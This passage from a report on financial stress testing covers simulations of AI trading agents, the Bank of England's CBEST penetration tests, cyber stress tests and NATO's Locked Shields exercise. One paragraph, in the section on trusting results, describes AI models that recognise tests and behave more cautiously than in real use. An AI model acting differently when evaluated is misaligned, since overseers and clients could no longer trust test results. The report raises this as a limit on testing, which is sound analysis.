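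A developer could learn something by giving the same news to 100 copies of its model and counting how many sell. But that would not reveal how many firms use the model, and testers need some kind of market to see what the copies do once the first sales have moved the price.

### Parliament asks for an AI stress test

The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. The committee also described the Bank's approach to AI in finance as "wait and see." Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter dated April 1.

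She agreed that stress tests are useful for understanding AI, but said the Bank would build AI scenarios into its existing tests rather than promising a separate AI stress test. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents might herd (all trade in the same direction). This only partly meets the committee's aim of making firms better prepared, because the lessons from a simulation run by central banks go mainly to the central banks.

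In a speech on June 30, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. If agents responded in the same way to the same triggers, they could make prices swing more in a crisis. She also wanted the simulations to explore remedies, such as giving agents goals that consider public policy, or a kill switch that stops trading across a whole market.

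Other officials have since raised similar concerns. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall has warned that trading agents might also collude. In the United States, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr spoke about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he also said AI agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank can respond.

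### Project Logos

Project Logos is the simulation work that Breeden described. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched it on June 4, 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), some portfolio managers in the simulation will be language models and others will follow fixed rules. The simulation is an agent-based model, in which the outcome results from the combined decisions of many separate participants.

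A fixed rule might be to hold 60% of a fund in shares and sell some whenever they exceed that proportion. Including managers that follow such rules helps to identify the cause of any herding. If they and the language models all sell together after a shock, the cause may be the market or the limits on the managers. If only the language models sell together, the cause is more likely to be something about the models.

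BIS's *Project Logos* poster lists further aims, including finding out what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether stress increases the correlation and which interventions change it. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not published any results, so the current evidence comes from smaller experiments.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

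In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that two economists had run with 32 financial professionals in London, using language models in place of the professionals. Herding here meant only ignoring one's own information to copy other traders.

The asset in the experiment is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and also sees the current price and all earlier trades. Before seeing the signal, each trader states what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A computer then picks one trader to trade and adjusts the price. This repeats for eight turns. Hansen and Lee used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

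In the first version, the price fully reflects each trade. One purchase raises it from 50 to 70. For a trader with a bad signal, that purchase and the signal cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 and the trader should sell at 70. Traders always do best by following their own signal. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models made the same trade whatever the signal in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals, and in every such case the models traded against the crowd.

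In the second version, the price moves too slowly because the pricing rule assumes that most trades are random. After two purchases, the price is only about 58, but a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at about 69, so buying along with everyone else is now profitable. The models still followed their own signals 97% of the time and never herded, although herding would have been the better choice in 37% of decisions.

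This independence was partly a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of decisions, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it put the value at 30, ignoring four earlier sales that suggested the asset was worthless. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A real firm would want that extra profit, so it might well train its agents to be less independent.

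The result is also weak evidence about firms that share a model, which Hansen and Lee acknowledge was not their subject. The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, whereas real firms often see the same news. In the second version, three of the four models followed their signals in every decision, so traders using those models would all have made the same trade if they had received the same signal.

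In the standard instructions, a white signal was good and a blue one bad. When Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red was good and green bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every trade backwards, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, behaved much as before. The older model's failure came closer to what regulators fear, because many funds relying on that model could all have made the same error at once.

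### Two kinds of AI investor in a run on a fund

Investors may withdraw from a sound fund simply because they expect others to. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, studied how AI investors behave in this situation. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw early and receive 1 each. To pay out 1, it has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the extra cost. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives:

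payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here θ is the health of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 if 29 others do, and an investor should stay if fewer than 20 others will withdraw. Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on what everyone else does.

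One kind of investor was a Q-learning program, which learned the value of each action by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which read a description of the fund and reasoned about it. Anand and colleagues first tested one investor of each kind alone, and both made roughly the right choice at every level of θ, but in groups of 30 they behaved very differently.

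Throughout the middle range, the Q-learning investors all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model investors split, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to stay, while some assumed the others would withdraw.

Copies of a model therefore don't always act alike, which counts against the simplest version of the worry about shared models. But they disagreed only where either choice was defensible. When θ was very low, they all withdrew, so plainly bad news could still make every copy leave at once.

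The researchers added a risk of default without changing the average payoff. The fund would pay its full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors often withdrew even when staying was better regardless of what the others did. Each default lowered the value they had learned for staying, so they stayed less and less often and had few chances to discover that it usually paid.

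Anand and colleagues point out that every agent pursued the goal it was given, yet the group could reach a result that was bad for everyone. The split among the language models is an interaction failure that the single-investor test could not have revealed. It is less clear whether the excessive withdrawals are an interaction failure, because the single-investor test did not include default and one Q-learning investor might have developed the same bias on its own.

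### Markets with smaller bubbles

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a classic experiment in which people reliably produce price bubbles. Traders start with cash and four shares. Each period, a share pays an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earns 5%, so a share is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout the 30 periods. The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market, and compared them with 19 markets of people.

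| Traders | Typical gap between price and true value of 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price) | 20.7 |

These gaps are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report. All six models kept prices far closer to the true value than people did, but Grok-2 and Mistral Large still produced small bubbles followed by crashes, and GPT-3.5 pushed prices steadily upward. When the researchers mixed all six models in one market, a bubble formed in one of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often that would happen, but they show that mixing models doesn't always prevent bubbles.

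The experiment was also unusually easy for a language model. The traders knew the dividends and the final value of a share, so a model could calculate the right price with one division, which nobody can do for a real company. The models also used less varied strategies than people did. That may keep prices steady when the shared strategy is right, but it leaves fewer traders to take the other side when the strategy is wrong.

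### What researchers put in and what emerges

We learn little from a simulated crash if the researchers told the agents to panic. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated a more realistic stock market, with a continuing list of buy and sell orders, and used written instructions to make models into value investors, speculators or market makers. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Prices emerged from the agents' trades, but the researcher chose the mix of strategies, which influenced whether bubbles formed.

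The same division applies to the other experiments.

| Experiment | Put in by the researchers | Emerged from the agents | A change that altered the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Separate signals and the rule for setting prices | Reliance on one's own signal | Telling the models when herding pays |
| Anand and colleagues | Payoffs and the cost of withdrawals | Split decisions, or excessive withdrawals | Removing the financial wording |
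| Henning and colleagues | A known dividend and an instruction to maximise profit | Prices near 14, with some bubbles | Using a different model |
| Lopez-Lira | Each agent's strategy | Prices and trading volumes | A different mix of strategies |

Wording can change language models' decisions even when the mathematics stays the same. When Anand and colleagues replaced "redeem" and "stay" with "Action A" and "Action B" and left out the fund, fewer language-model investors chose the equivalent of withdrawing. The researchers suspect that talk of money makes the models more cautious. Yet the models in Hansen and Lee's experiment traded much as before when told that the currency was worthless, or that each unit was worth a million pounds, changes that would affect people.

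Researchers can guard against this sensitivity by repeating each simulation with several models and wordings. If agents sell together in nearly all versions, the herding probably comes from the market's structure or from something the models share. If the herding appears with only one wording, that wording may have caused it, though a real firm could still use the same words.

### Checking a simulation against real markets

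To test whether a simulation is realistic, regulators would have to know which AI systems firms trade with and how much money each one controls. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect this information. A complete list of models would not be enough, because how a firm's agent trades also depends on its instructions, its data, its trading limits and the people who can overrule it.

Regulators could then publish a prediction, such as how much of one asset the agents would sell after a given shock, and compare it with what happens in the next crisis. Hansen and Lee doubt that anyone can yet measure AI's effect on herding in real markets. Few traders have handed decisions to AI, and traders who sell together may have received the same bad news separately. Replaying an old crisis would be easier but less convincing, since a language model's training data probably includes how it ended.

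Only some simulations should be judged by how closely their agents resemble human traders. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* uses language models as virtual human investors and is offered as a place to test policies. A project like this has to show that its investors behave like people, which the bubble experiment and the simulated patients in the Oxford trial give reason to doubt. The models in Project Logos represent AI portfolio managers, so they need to resemble the agents that firms will use rather than people.

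### How far to trust the results

The best argument for simulating AI traders is that testers can run the software itself, whereas the Bank of England's exercise had to rely on what firms said they would do. A tester can put an AI agent through the same crash a thousand times, then change one detail and see how it trades. Testers can also try a market-wide kill switch without stopping a real market.

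Observation may become more important if AI agents turn out to be hard to understand. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to predict what agents will do. If so, interviewing a fund's managers would reveal little about its agent. But the same problem limits simulation, because testers who can't explain an agent's behaviour can't be sure it will continue in conditions they haven't tried. Brunnermeier recommends separating markets so that some keep a human fallback.

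An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Breeden noted in her June speech that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A simulated market with round numbers and only a few assets would be easy to recognise, and an agent that trades cautiously there might trade less cautiously with a client's money.

Results also go out of date. *TraderTalk* (2024) notes that a model update can make a study obsolete, and that researchers have no agreed way to calibrate agent-based models (set their numbers to match reality). Developers have since released newer versions of every language model used in these experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed steady when the colours changed, which suggests that some faults will disappear, but a new model could bring new ones. Regulators would have to rerun their simulations whenever firms switched models.

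Simulated traders, like simulated patients, are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how likely or how large those faults would be. For example, the strength of the Q-learning investors' aversion to default depends on invented payoffs, but a firm that trains its agents by trial and error can check directly whether they have learned the same aversion.

The benefits agency could use the method for the software parts of its system. If many claimants relied on AI assistants to deal with the agency, those assistants might all respond to a rule change in the same hour. The agency could run several hundred of them against a copy of its claims system, announce the change and count the duplicate claims and appeals.

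## Attacks on live banks and rehearsed outages: CBEST and the UK cyber stress tests

A copy of a claims system contains the software but not the people around it, such as the helpdesk worker who resets a forgotten password. To test the people too, British regulators have had security companies attack banks' real systems since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. This is a form of threat-led penetration testing, in which testers break into an organisation's live systems with its consent, imitating the attackers most likely to target it. The regulators also run cyber stress tests, in which they assume that an attack or outage has already happened and examine how the whole financial sector would cope.

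### How a CBEST works

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for the firms taking part, divides the work into four phases.

| Phase | Typical length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | The regulator and the bank agree what to test, and the bank hires the testers |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | A security company works out who might attack the bank and how |
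| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Testers attack the live systems, then assess how well the bank detected and responded to them |
| Closure | 4 weeks | The bank and the regulator agree a repair plan |

In practice, the whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average.

The regulator first chooses the bank's "important business services", such as making payments, whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The bank then lists the main systems behind each service, and it agrees with the regulator what the testers should try to do to them, such as steal data, alter it or make a system unavailable. Because the scope starts from a service rather than a piece of software, it includes the staff, procedures and outside suppliers that the service needs.

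Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test. Its members are senior people at the top of the reporting chain for security incidents, and usually one expert for each system. They refer to the bank by a code name in all documents. The bank's own security staff, the blue team, do not know about the test, so they should respond to a warning as they would on any other day.

In the second phase, the threat intelligence company studies the bank as an attacker would, including any information the bank has made public by accident. It combines this with evidence about real criminals and hostile states to write several attack scenarios. It must always consider a dishonest employee and a compromised supplier. Real attackers can spend months preparing and ignore the law, so the bank gives the company information about its organisation and systems to partly offset these advantages.

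If the company finds a serious weakness at this stage, it must tell the control group immediately, and the bank can repair it. The testers may later act as if the weakness were still there, so the repair does not end the scenario early.

During the attack, the testers try to reach the agreed targets and usually report to the control group and the regulator every week. If they make slow progress, the control group can help them reach the next stage. For example, it might give them an ordinary employee's account to find out how far an intruder could get with it. The regulator must agree to this help, and the testers must record it. Readers of the results need that record because reaching a target with help does not prove that an outsider could have reached it alone.

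The testers interview the security staff only after the attack is over. They then meet the control group and the regulator to review what they achieved and what they could have done with more time. A CBEST assessment has no pass mark. The bank writes a repair plan, and the regulator follows progress on it for another 6 to 12 months or longer.

### Keeping the test safe and honest

The tests target systems that handle real customers' money, so the control group can halt them at any time. Testers need accreditation from the Bank of England and a written plan for managing the risks. They also need legal permission, since breaking into a computer without it is a crime. If a scenario involves destroying data, the testers can continue only until they are in a position to destroy it.

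Other rules guard against biased results, because the bank hires the testers and both may prefer a flattering report. The testing companies must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left vulnerable systems out of the scope, warned its security staff about the test or pressed the testers to soften their findings. The bank must report testers who manipulate the results. Regulators also encourage banks to use a different company each time. These rules still depend partly on testers' willingness to report the bank that hired them.

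### What the testers found in 2025

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) combines the results of 13 tests. The testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The regulators did not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

Many of the weaknesses were technical. Some firms had not installed security updates or had set up similar machines inconsistently. Others had weak passwords, poorly encrypted data or accounts with more access than their users needed. Some networks lacked barriers between important systems, or between development systems and those that serve customers. Badly tuned monitoring also let testers go unnoticed early in an attack.

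Other weaknesses came from staff and procedures. Employees fell for fake messages and kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Job descriptions and social media posts gave away details that helped the testers. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was contacting them.

The helpdesk problem is an example of an interaction failure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre notes in the same publication that the criminal group Scattered Spider has persuaded helpdesk workers to reset passwords and the tokens used for a second login check. A test of the login software alone would find nothing wrong, because after a reset the software works as designed and admits whoever holds the valid password and token. The helpdesk worker may also have followed the bank's procedure for an employee who can't log in.

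Firms also rated how well they gather and use information about attackers, and on average they beat their own targets in every area. Testers could still succeed because a bank can know a great deal about its attackers and yet leave passwords in a spreadsheet. A high score for one part of a bank's defences is therefore weak evidence that the defences as a whole will hold.

The tests keep finding the same basic weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had already stressed basic security practices "again". This could mean banks fail to make lasting repairs, or only that regulators test different firms each year and find similar faults. The published findings combine all the firms, so outsiders can't tell which. The regulators warn that quick fixes often leave underlying causes in place, such as poor records of what equipment a firm owns. Knight Capital made a similar mistake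 after its smaller loss in 2011.

### The European duty to test

The closest equivalent in the European Union is TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks introduced in 2018. It also simulates attacks on live systems, as *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* notes. Countries could at first choose whether to adopt it.

The EU has since made this kind of testing a legal duty. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, national authorities must select financial firms according to their importance and the risks in their technology. These firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, although an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. All but the smallest firms must also run simpler tests every year on the systems behind their critical functions.

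CBEST tests don't follow a fixed schedule. The UK regulators regularly agree a list of firms to test, and they can add one that has just had a serious incident. A firm can also volunteer. This lets regulators concentrate on the firms that worry them most, but an important firm can more easily go many years without a test than under the European approach. The United States relies more on discussion-based exercises, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

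### Is it worth attacking a live bank?

The most serious worry is that testers could cause the kind of outage they are meant to prevent. Testing a copy of the systems would be safer, but the copy might not contain the fault. Engineers copying Knight's eight servers, for example, would probably have installed the new code on all of them and so left out the fault. A copy also has no helpdesk or staff who keep passwords in shared folders. Regulators therefore insist on testing live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and rely on the control group to stop the test before it does damage.

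Another objection is that one test occupies senior staff, regulators and specialist testers for most of a year, so regulators can test only a few firms at a time. In 2024 they introduced a lighter version called STAR-FS, which the firm leads itself. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* says that STAR-FS takes less effort from both firms and regulators and is open to more firms. It should still be more independent than a firm's ordinary security tests, though a firm that runs its own exercise has more opportunity to steer it away from embarrassing systems.

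The results are also largely secret. Until 2023 regulators shared them only with the firms that took part, according to the law firm Linklaters (2023). Regulators now publish common findings without naming the firms. They have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed report on a bank's weaknesses would help real attackers. But customers cannot find out whether their bank did badly, and independent researchers cannot check whether banks improve after a test.

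Finally, a CBEST test covers a few services over a few months. A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls the tests "limited point in time assessments" and argues that they should supplement continuous, partly automated testing inside each firm. The two would work well together because automated checks can find a missing security update the day after it comes out, while human testers are better placed to discover that an attacker can get round the login system with a friendly phone call.

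The scope may also exclude some attacks, such as physical break-ins and floods of traffic that overwhelm a website. Because the testers stop before causing damage, the bank never has to restore corrupted records or explain to other banks why its payments have stopped. Cyber stress tests examine how a bank would handle that kind of disruption.

### How long a service can be down

Since firms can't prevent every disruption, UK regulators require them to set an impact tolerance for each important service. This is the longest the service can be disrupted before the harm becomes unacceptable. Firms must then show that they could restore the service within that time after a severe but plausible event.

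The benefits agency could set one too. Suppose it decides that no claim may wait more than three days. Its caseworkers can normally just keep up with 1,000 new claims a day. If the AI model fails and each claim takes 15 minutes instead of six, they can handle only 400:

growth of the queue = 1,000 − 400 = 600 claims a day

After five days the queue holds 3,000 claims, which is three days' work once the model is running again. The agency therefore has five days to restore the model or find another way to process claims. It also needs extra staff afterwards, because at its normal speed it can only keep up with new claims, not clear the queue. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the deadline or the need for extra staff.

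For the financial system as a whole, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects firms to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. The committee revised this standard after a 2022 stress test on retail payments. It accepts that restoring a service too quickly could sometimes do more harm than good, for instance if nobody yet knows which records an attacker has changed. In that case, firms should limit the damage in other ways, such as giving customers an overdraft so they can still buy things.

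### The 2024 stress test: when caution spreads the damage

In the 2024 test, participants responded to a suspected cyberattack that might have corrupted the records used to settle transactions (complete the exchange of money and securities after a trade). They also worked through a confirmed attack and a longer one. Banks took part, along with insurers and building societies that used the disrupted services. Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) wrote to firms with the results in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*.

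Participants were good at modelling the event and planning their own recovery. Most understood less well how their decisions might harm the rest of the system. Some chose to process no transactions during the disruption because a partial service would make it harder to reconcile their records later. That may be sensible for one bank, but it delays payments that other firms are waiting for.

Suppose bank A owes £100 million to bank B, which needs the money to pay bank C, which needs it to pay bank D. If A stops all payments and the others have no spare cash, £300 million of payments fail even though only A has a technical problem. If A can pay B by hand, all three payments go through. Lending B £100 million would also allow B and C to pay.

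A capital stress test would not find this problem, because a bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to send a payment. Some service providers in the 2024 test were willing to lend to customers whose money was stuck, but they could not be sure they could keep lending in a longer crisis, because they did not know enough about how much customers would need. The Bank's market exercise had found a similar mismatch over repo loans.

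Some participants also believed that the rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting urgent payments first. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces those rules, replied that prioritising urgent payments to protect the financial system was unlikely to break them, and that processing payments strictly in the order they arrived, without considering the wider effects, was more likely to do so. A stress test is a cheap way to discover this kind of misunderstanding, which software testing would not reveal.

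Disconnection posed a harder problem. When one bank suffers an attack, others may cut their connections to it, or to shared infrastructure, to stop the attack from spreading. But disconnecting can block the manual workarounds that would keep urgent payments moving. Before reconnecting, firms want independent assurance that it is safe, and participants acknowledged that getting this assurance might take longer than the disruption they could tolerate. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest that firms look into keeping a reduced connection for emergencies.

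All of this depends on what firms told the Bank in workshops and in the data they submitted. The test was voluntary and no firm's systems actually failed, so it cannot show whether manual workarounds would work under pressure. Some participants had not tried all of their workarounds.

Other authorities have concentrated on individual banks. Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement* describes a European Central Bank exercise in which 109 banks each had to respond to an attack that got past every defence and badly affected the databases of their core systems. The exercise tests recovery in more banks, but a bank handling its own emergency won't necessarily discover that another bank plans to disconnect from it.

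### Rehearsing the failure of a cloud provider

The next test launched in April 2026. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says it explores the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. Many banks rent computing power from the same few cloud companies, so one failure could affect several banks at once. The test runs throughout the year, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027.

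The Bank aligned the scenario with SIMEX26, the latest of the exercises that the financial industry and the authorities run together every two years to rehearse how the sector would coordinate its response. The 2024 exercise, described in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), simulated an infrastructure failure severe enough to require a total shutdown. Using related scenarios in 2026 could help the Bank check the stress test against the SIMEX. For instance, the stress test might show that a workaround takes six hours, while the SIMEX shows that firms need eight hours to agree to use it.

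An outage in July 2024 had already shown how far a supplier's mistake can spread. On July 19, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that protects Windows computers from hackers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems that day, although nobody had attacked them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

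CrowdStrike later traced the crash to an update that made its program check 21 inputs when another part of the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never tried to read it. A bank with excellent defences could have suffered as badly as any other, because the software that failed was part of those defences.

A second real outage came while the 2026 stress test was still running. On October 20, a failure at Google Cloud in London disrupted services at Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut, as BNN Bloomberg's *Google Cloud outage hits U.K. banks* (2026) reports. In *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, Neely (2026), a technology adviser, attributes the failure to a power problem in a single zone of Google's London infrastructure. Revolut's app and cards were still not fully working at 5 p.m. Neely contrasts Revolut with Monzo, which maintains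 a completely separate backup bank for such an event. The harm therefore depended on how each bank had prepared as well as on Google.

The Bank can now compare what firms said they would do in a cloud failure with what they did. The comparison will be limited, since an outage lasting hours in one place is a poor guide to the longer failure of a whole provider. The authorities also have new powers to question suppliers directly. Since July 13, 2026, UK regulators have directly overseen four cloud providers as "critical third parties", according to Neely. Before that, they had to rely on the banks' duties to supervise their suppliers.

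### Where AI enters

AI affects these tests because attackers use it, banks build it into their services, and many banks buy it from the same companies. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in autumn 2026 that AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber" since the spring, Claims Journal reports.

AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws more quickly and write more convincing fake messages. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of these abilities had no active defenders, so they could not show whether a model would get past a well-defended target. A CBEST has defenders, as well as real staff who might believe a fake message, so giving the testers AI tools could answer that question. Letting an AI agent act on its own inside a live bank would be much riskier, because the control group would need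 to stop it faster than it could do damage.

Defenders use AI to find flaws too, which gives banks more fixes to install, and any fix could cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's update did. In May 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks published fixes for 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, most of them found by AI, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. Banks have to test and install such fixes quickly. If a bank installs 20 updates a month and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, it can expect one outage every ten months. With 200 updates a month, it can expect one every month, or two if rushed testing doubles the risk of each update. The Bank of England expects more errors and disruption of this kind even if defenders stay ahead of attackers.

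A CBEST can in principle include AI that a bank uses in an important service, since the scope covers all the technology behind the service. For example, testers could try to alter the data fed to a fraud-detection model. But none of the weaknesses reported from the 2025 tests was specific to AI.

The Bank is also concerned that firms may come to rely on a few AI companies for their cyber defences. If one of those companies had an outage, or shut down its service as a precaution, many banks could lose the same protection at once. The cloud scenario in the 2026 test is good practice for this, but losing an AI model may be harder to deal with than losing cloud servers. A bank that switches to another company's model may get different answers to the same questions, so it would have to check the new model's work during the crisis.

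Tests aimed at AI are still in preparation. The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) says that the Bank has promised to add AI scenarios to its tests and is considering CBEST and STAR-FS for them. The Bank wants the new scenarios to put more weight on attacks that hit several firms at once. Each CBEST test targets one firm, so covering such attacks would mean either coordinating secret tests at several banks or leaving them to the stress tests, where firms describe their response but do not have to carry it out.

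## Attack and defence on a cyber range: Locked Shields

Testers who attack a live bank have to stop before they destroy anything. On a cyber range, an isolated copy of computer networks, attackers can destroy systems because no real customers depend on them. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs the largest exercise of this kind, Locked Shields, from Tallinn, Estonia. Researchers also use ranges to test AI models as both attackers and defenders.

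### How organisers build a range

The simplest ranges are a few virtual machines with planted weaknesses. Only the attacker uses them, and nothing changes unless the attacker changes it. A large exercise adds several elements that make the range more realistic, but each still leaves something out.

| Element | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Copied networks | Attackers can wreck systems without harming anyone | Old software and odd settings that nobody thought to copy |
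| Background traffic | Attackers can hide in it, and defenders can raise false alarms | The habits of one organisation's staff |
| Simulated users | Defenders learn whether people can still do their work | Whether real staff would fall for a trick |
| Industrial equipment | A software fault can become a power cut | The size and age of a real power grid |
| Red team | Attackers react to what defenders do | Attackers who wait for months |
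| Automatic scoring | Organisers can compare many teams at once | Harm that no check measures |

*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) explains that the simulated users at Locked Shields are people who play office staff. They try to use each team's systems and ask for help when something doesn't work. When the red team needs someone to open a malicious file, it asks one of them to do so, as if they had been tricked. The exercise therefore tests how a team copes after an employee's mistake, not how often employees make one. The benefits agency could use a range to study what happens once an intruder has a caseworker's account, but it would have to send fake emails to its real caseworkers to learn how many would give their accounts away.

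Background traffic makes attacks harder to spot. Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025), in *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*, published a 31.6-hour recording of the 2024 rehearsal. It covers about 13,000 network addresses, of which only 372 belonged to the red team. A popular intrusion detector raised many alarms when no attack was under way.

Each blue team looks after more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including industrial control systems and 5G equipment. Some of the teams' networks are connected, and neighbouring teams need those connections to distribute power. A team that blocks all outside connections to protect itself could leave a neighbour without electricity.

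### Two days defending Berylia

Locked Shields has grown from four nations and 60 people in 2010 to more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, as Kovacs reports in *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The scenario involves two fictional island countries, Berylia and Crimsonia. The red team attacks on behalf of Crimsonia, and each of the 16 blue teams plays a multinational reaction force that has come to help Berylia. The main exercise days were April 22 and 23, after nine days of training and familiarisation, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Most teams worked from their own countries.

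CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports about 8,000 attacks on targets including power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and the software armies use to manage a battle. The organisers also added an election system. Elections test more than technical skill, since a team could keep every vote intact and still fail if it left a rumour of tampering unanswered.

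Three other groups run the exercise. A green team builds and maintains the networks, a yellow team assesses the blue teams' reports, and a white team controls events and includes specialists in law and the media. The three highest-scoring blue teams in 2026 were joint teams from France and Sweden; Latvia and Singapore; and Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

### Why switching everything off does not win

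The surest way to protect a computer from hackers is to disconnect it. The organisers discourage this by making the total points for keeping services running equal to the total for resisting attacks. If each total is 100, a team that disconnects everything scores 100 for resisting attacks and nothing for its services, the same overall score as a team that keeps every service running but lets every attack succeed.

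A program checks each team's services every few minutes and deducts points for those that don't respond. Since 2021 the uptime score has followed an S-shaped curve. The idea is that users hardly mind a short outage but quickly lose patience as it continues, and that a service that works 10% of the time is about as useless as one that works 5%. Mäses and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether real users feel this way.

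A team could easily fool automatic checks with a dummy service that answers the checking program but does nothing for users, so the people playing office staff try the services too. The benefits agency would also need both kinds of check, since its website could respond normally while rejecting every document that claimants upload.

According to Mäses and colleagues, blue teams usually lose points for downtime because they overprotect their own systems. The red team mostly leaves attacks on availability until the final stages.

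Between 25% and 35% of the points usually come from non-technical work. Teams write situation reports for senior officers, answer legal questions and deal with journalists and social media. Locked Shields therefore tests an organisation as well as its software. A press officer can't tell the public which services are safe to use until the technical staff have found out and passed the information on.

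Tammsoo's master's thesis, *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (2026), gives detailed scores for four of the 18 teams that took part in 2024.

| Points in 2024 | Team F | Team H | Team J | Team P | Average of all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to attacks | −6,361 | −9,610 | −4,291 | −4,658 | −8,938 |
| Services available and usable | 25,488 | 23,319 | 25,386 | 26,834 | 24,087 |
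| Reports | 14,714 | 13,782 | 16,267 | 13,989 | 14,251 |
| Forensics | 6,210 | 8,406 | 7,989 | 8,518 | 7,608 |
| Legal advice | 9,511 | 14,505 | 12,158 | 14,478 | 12,226 |
| Public communication | 4,789 | 4,667 | 4,851 | 4,667 | 5,192 |
| Total, with small bonuses and penalties | 54,003 | 55,069 | 62,527 | 63,053 | 54,246 |

Team H lost over 3,000 more points to attacks than team F and was worse at keeping services running, yet it finished about 1,000 points ahead. Its legal work alone earned almost 5,000 points more than team F's. Legal advice matters in a crisis, but a high legal score can offset weaker technical defence in the total, so anyone choosing a team to defend a power station should look at the separate scores.

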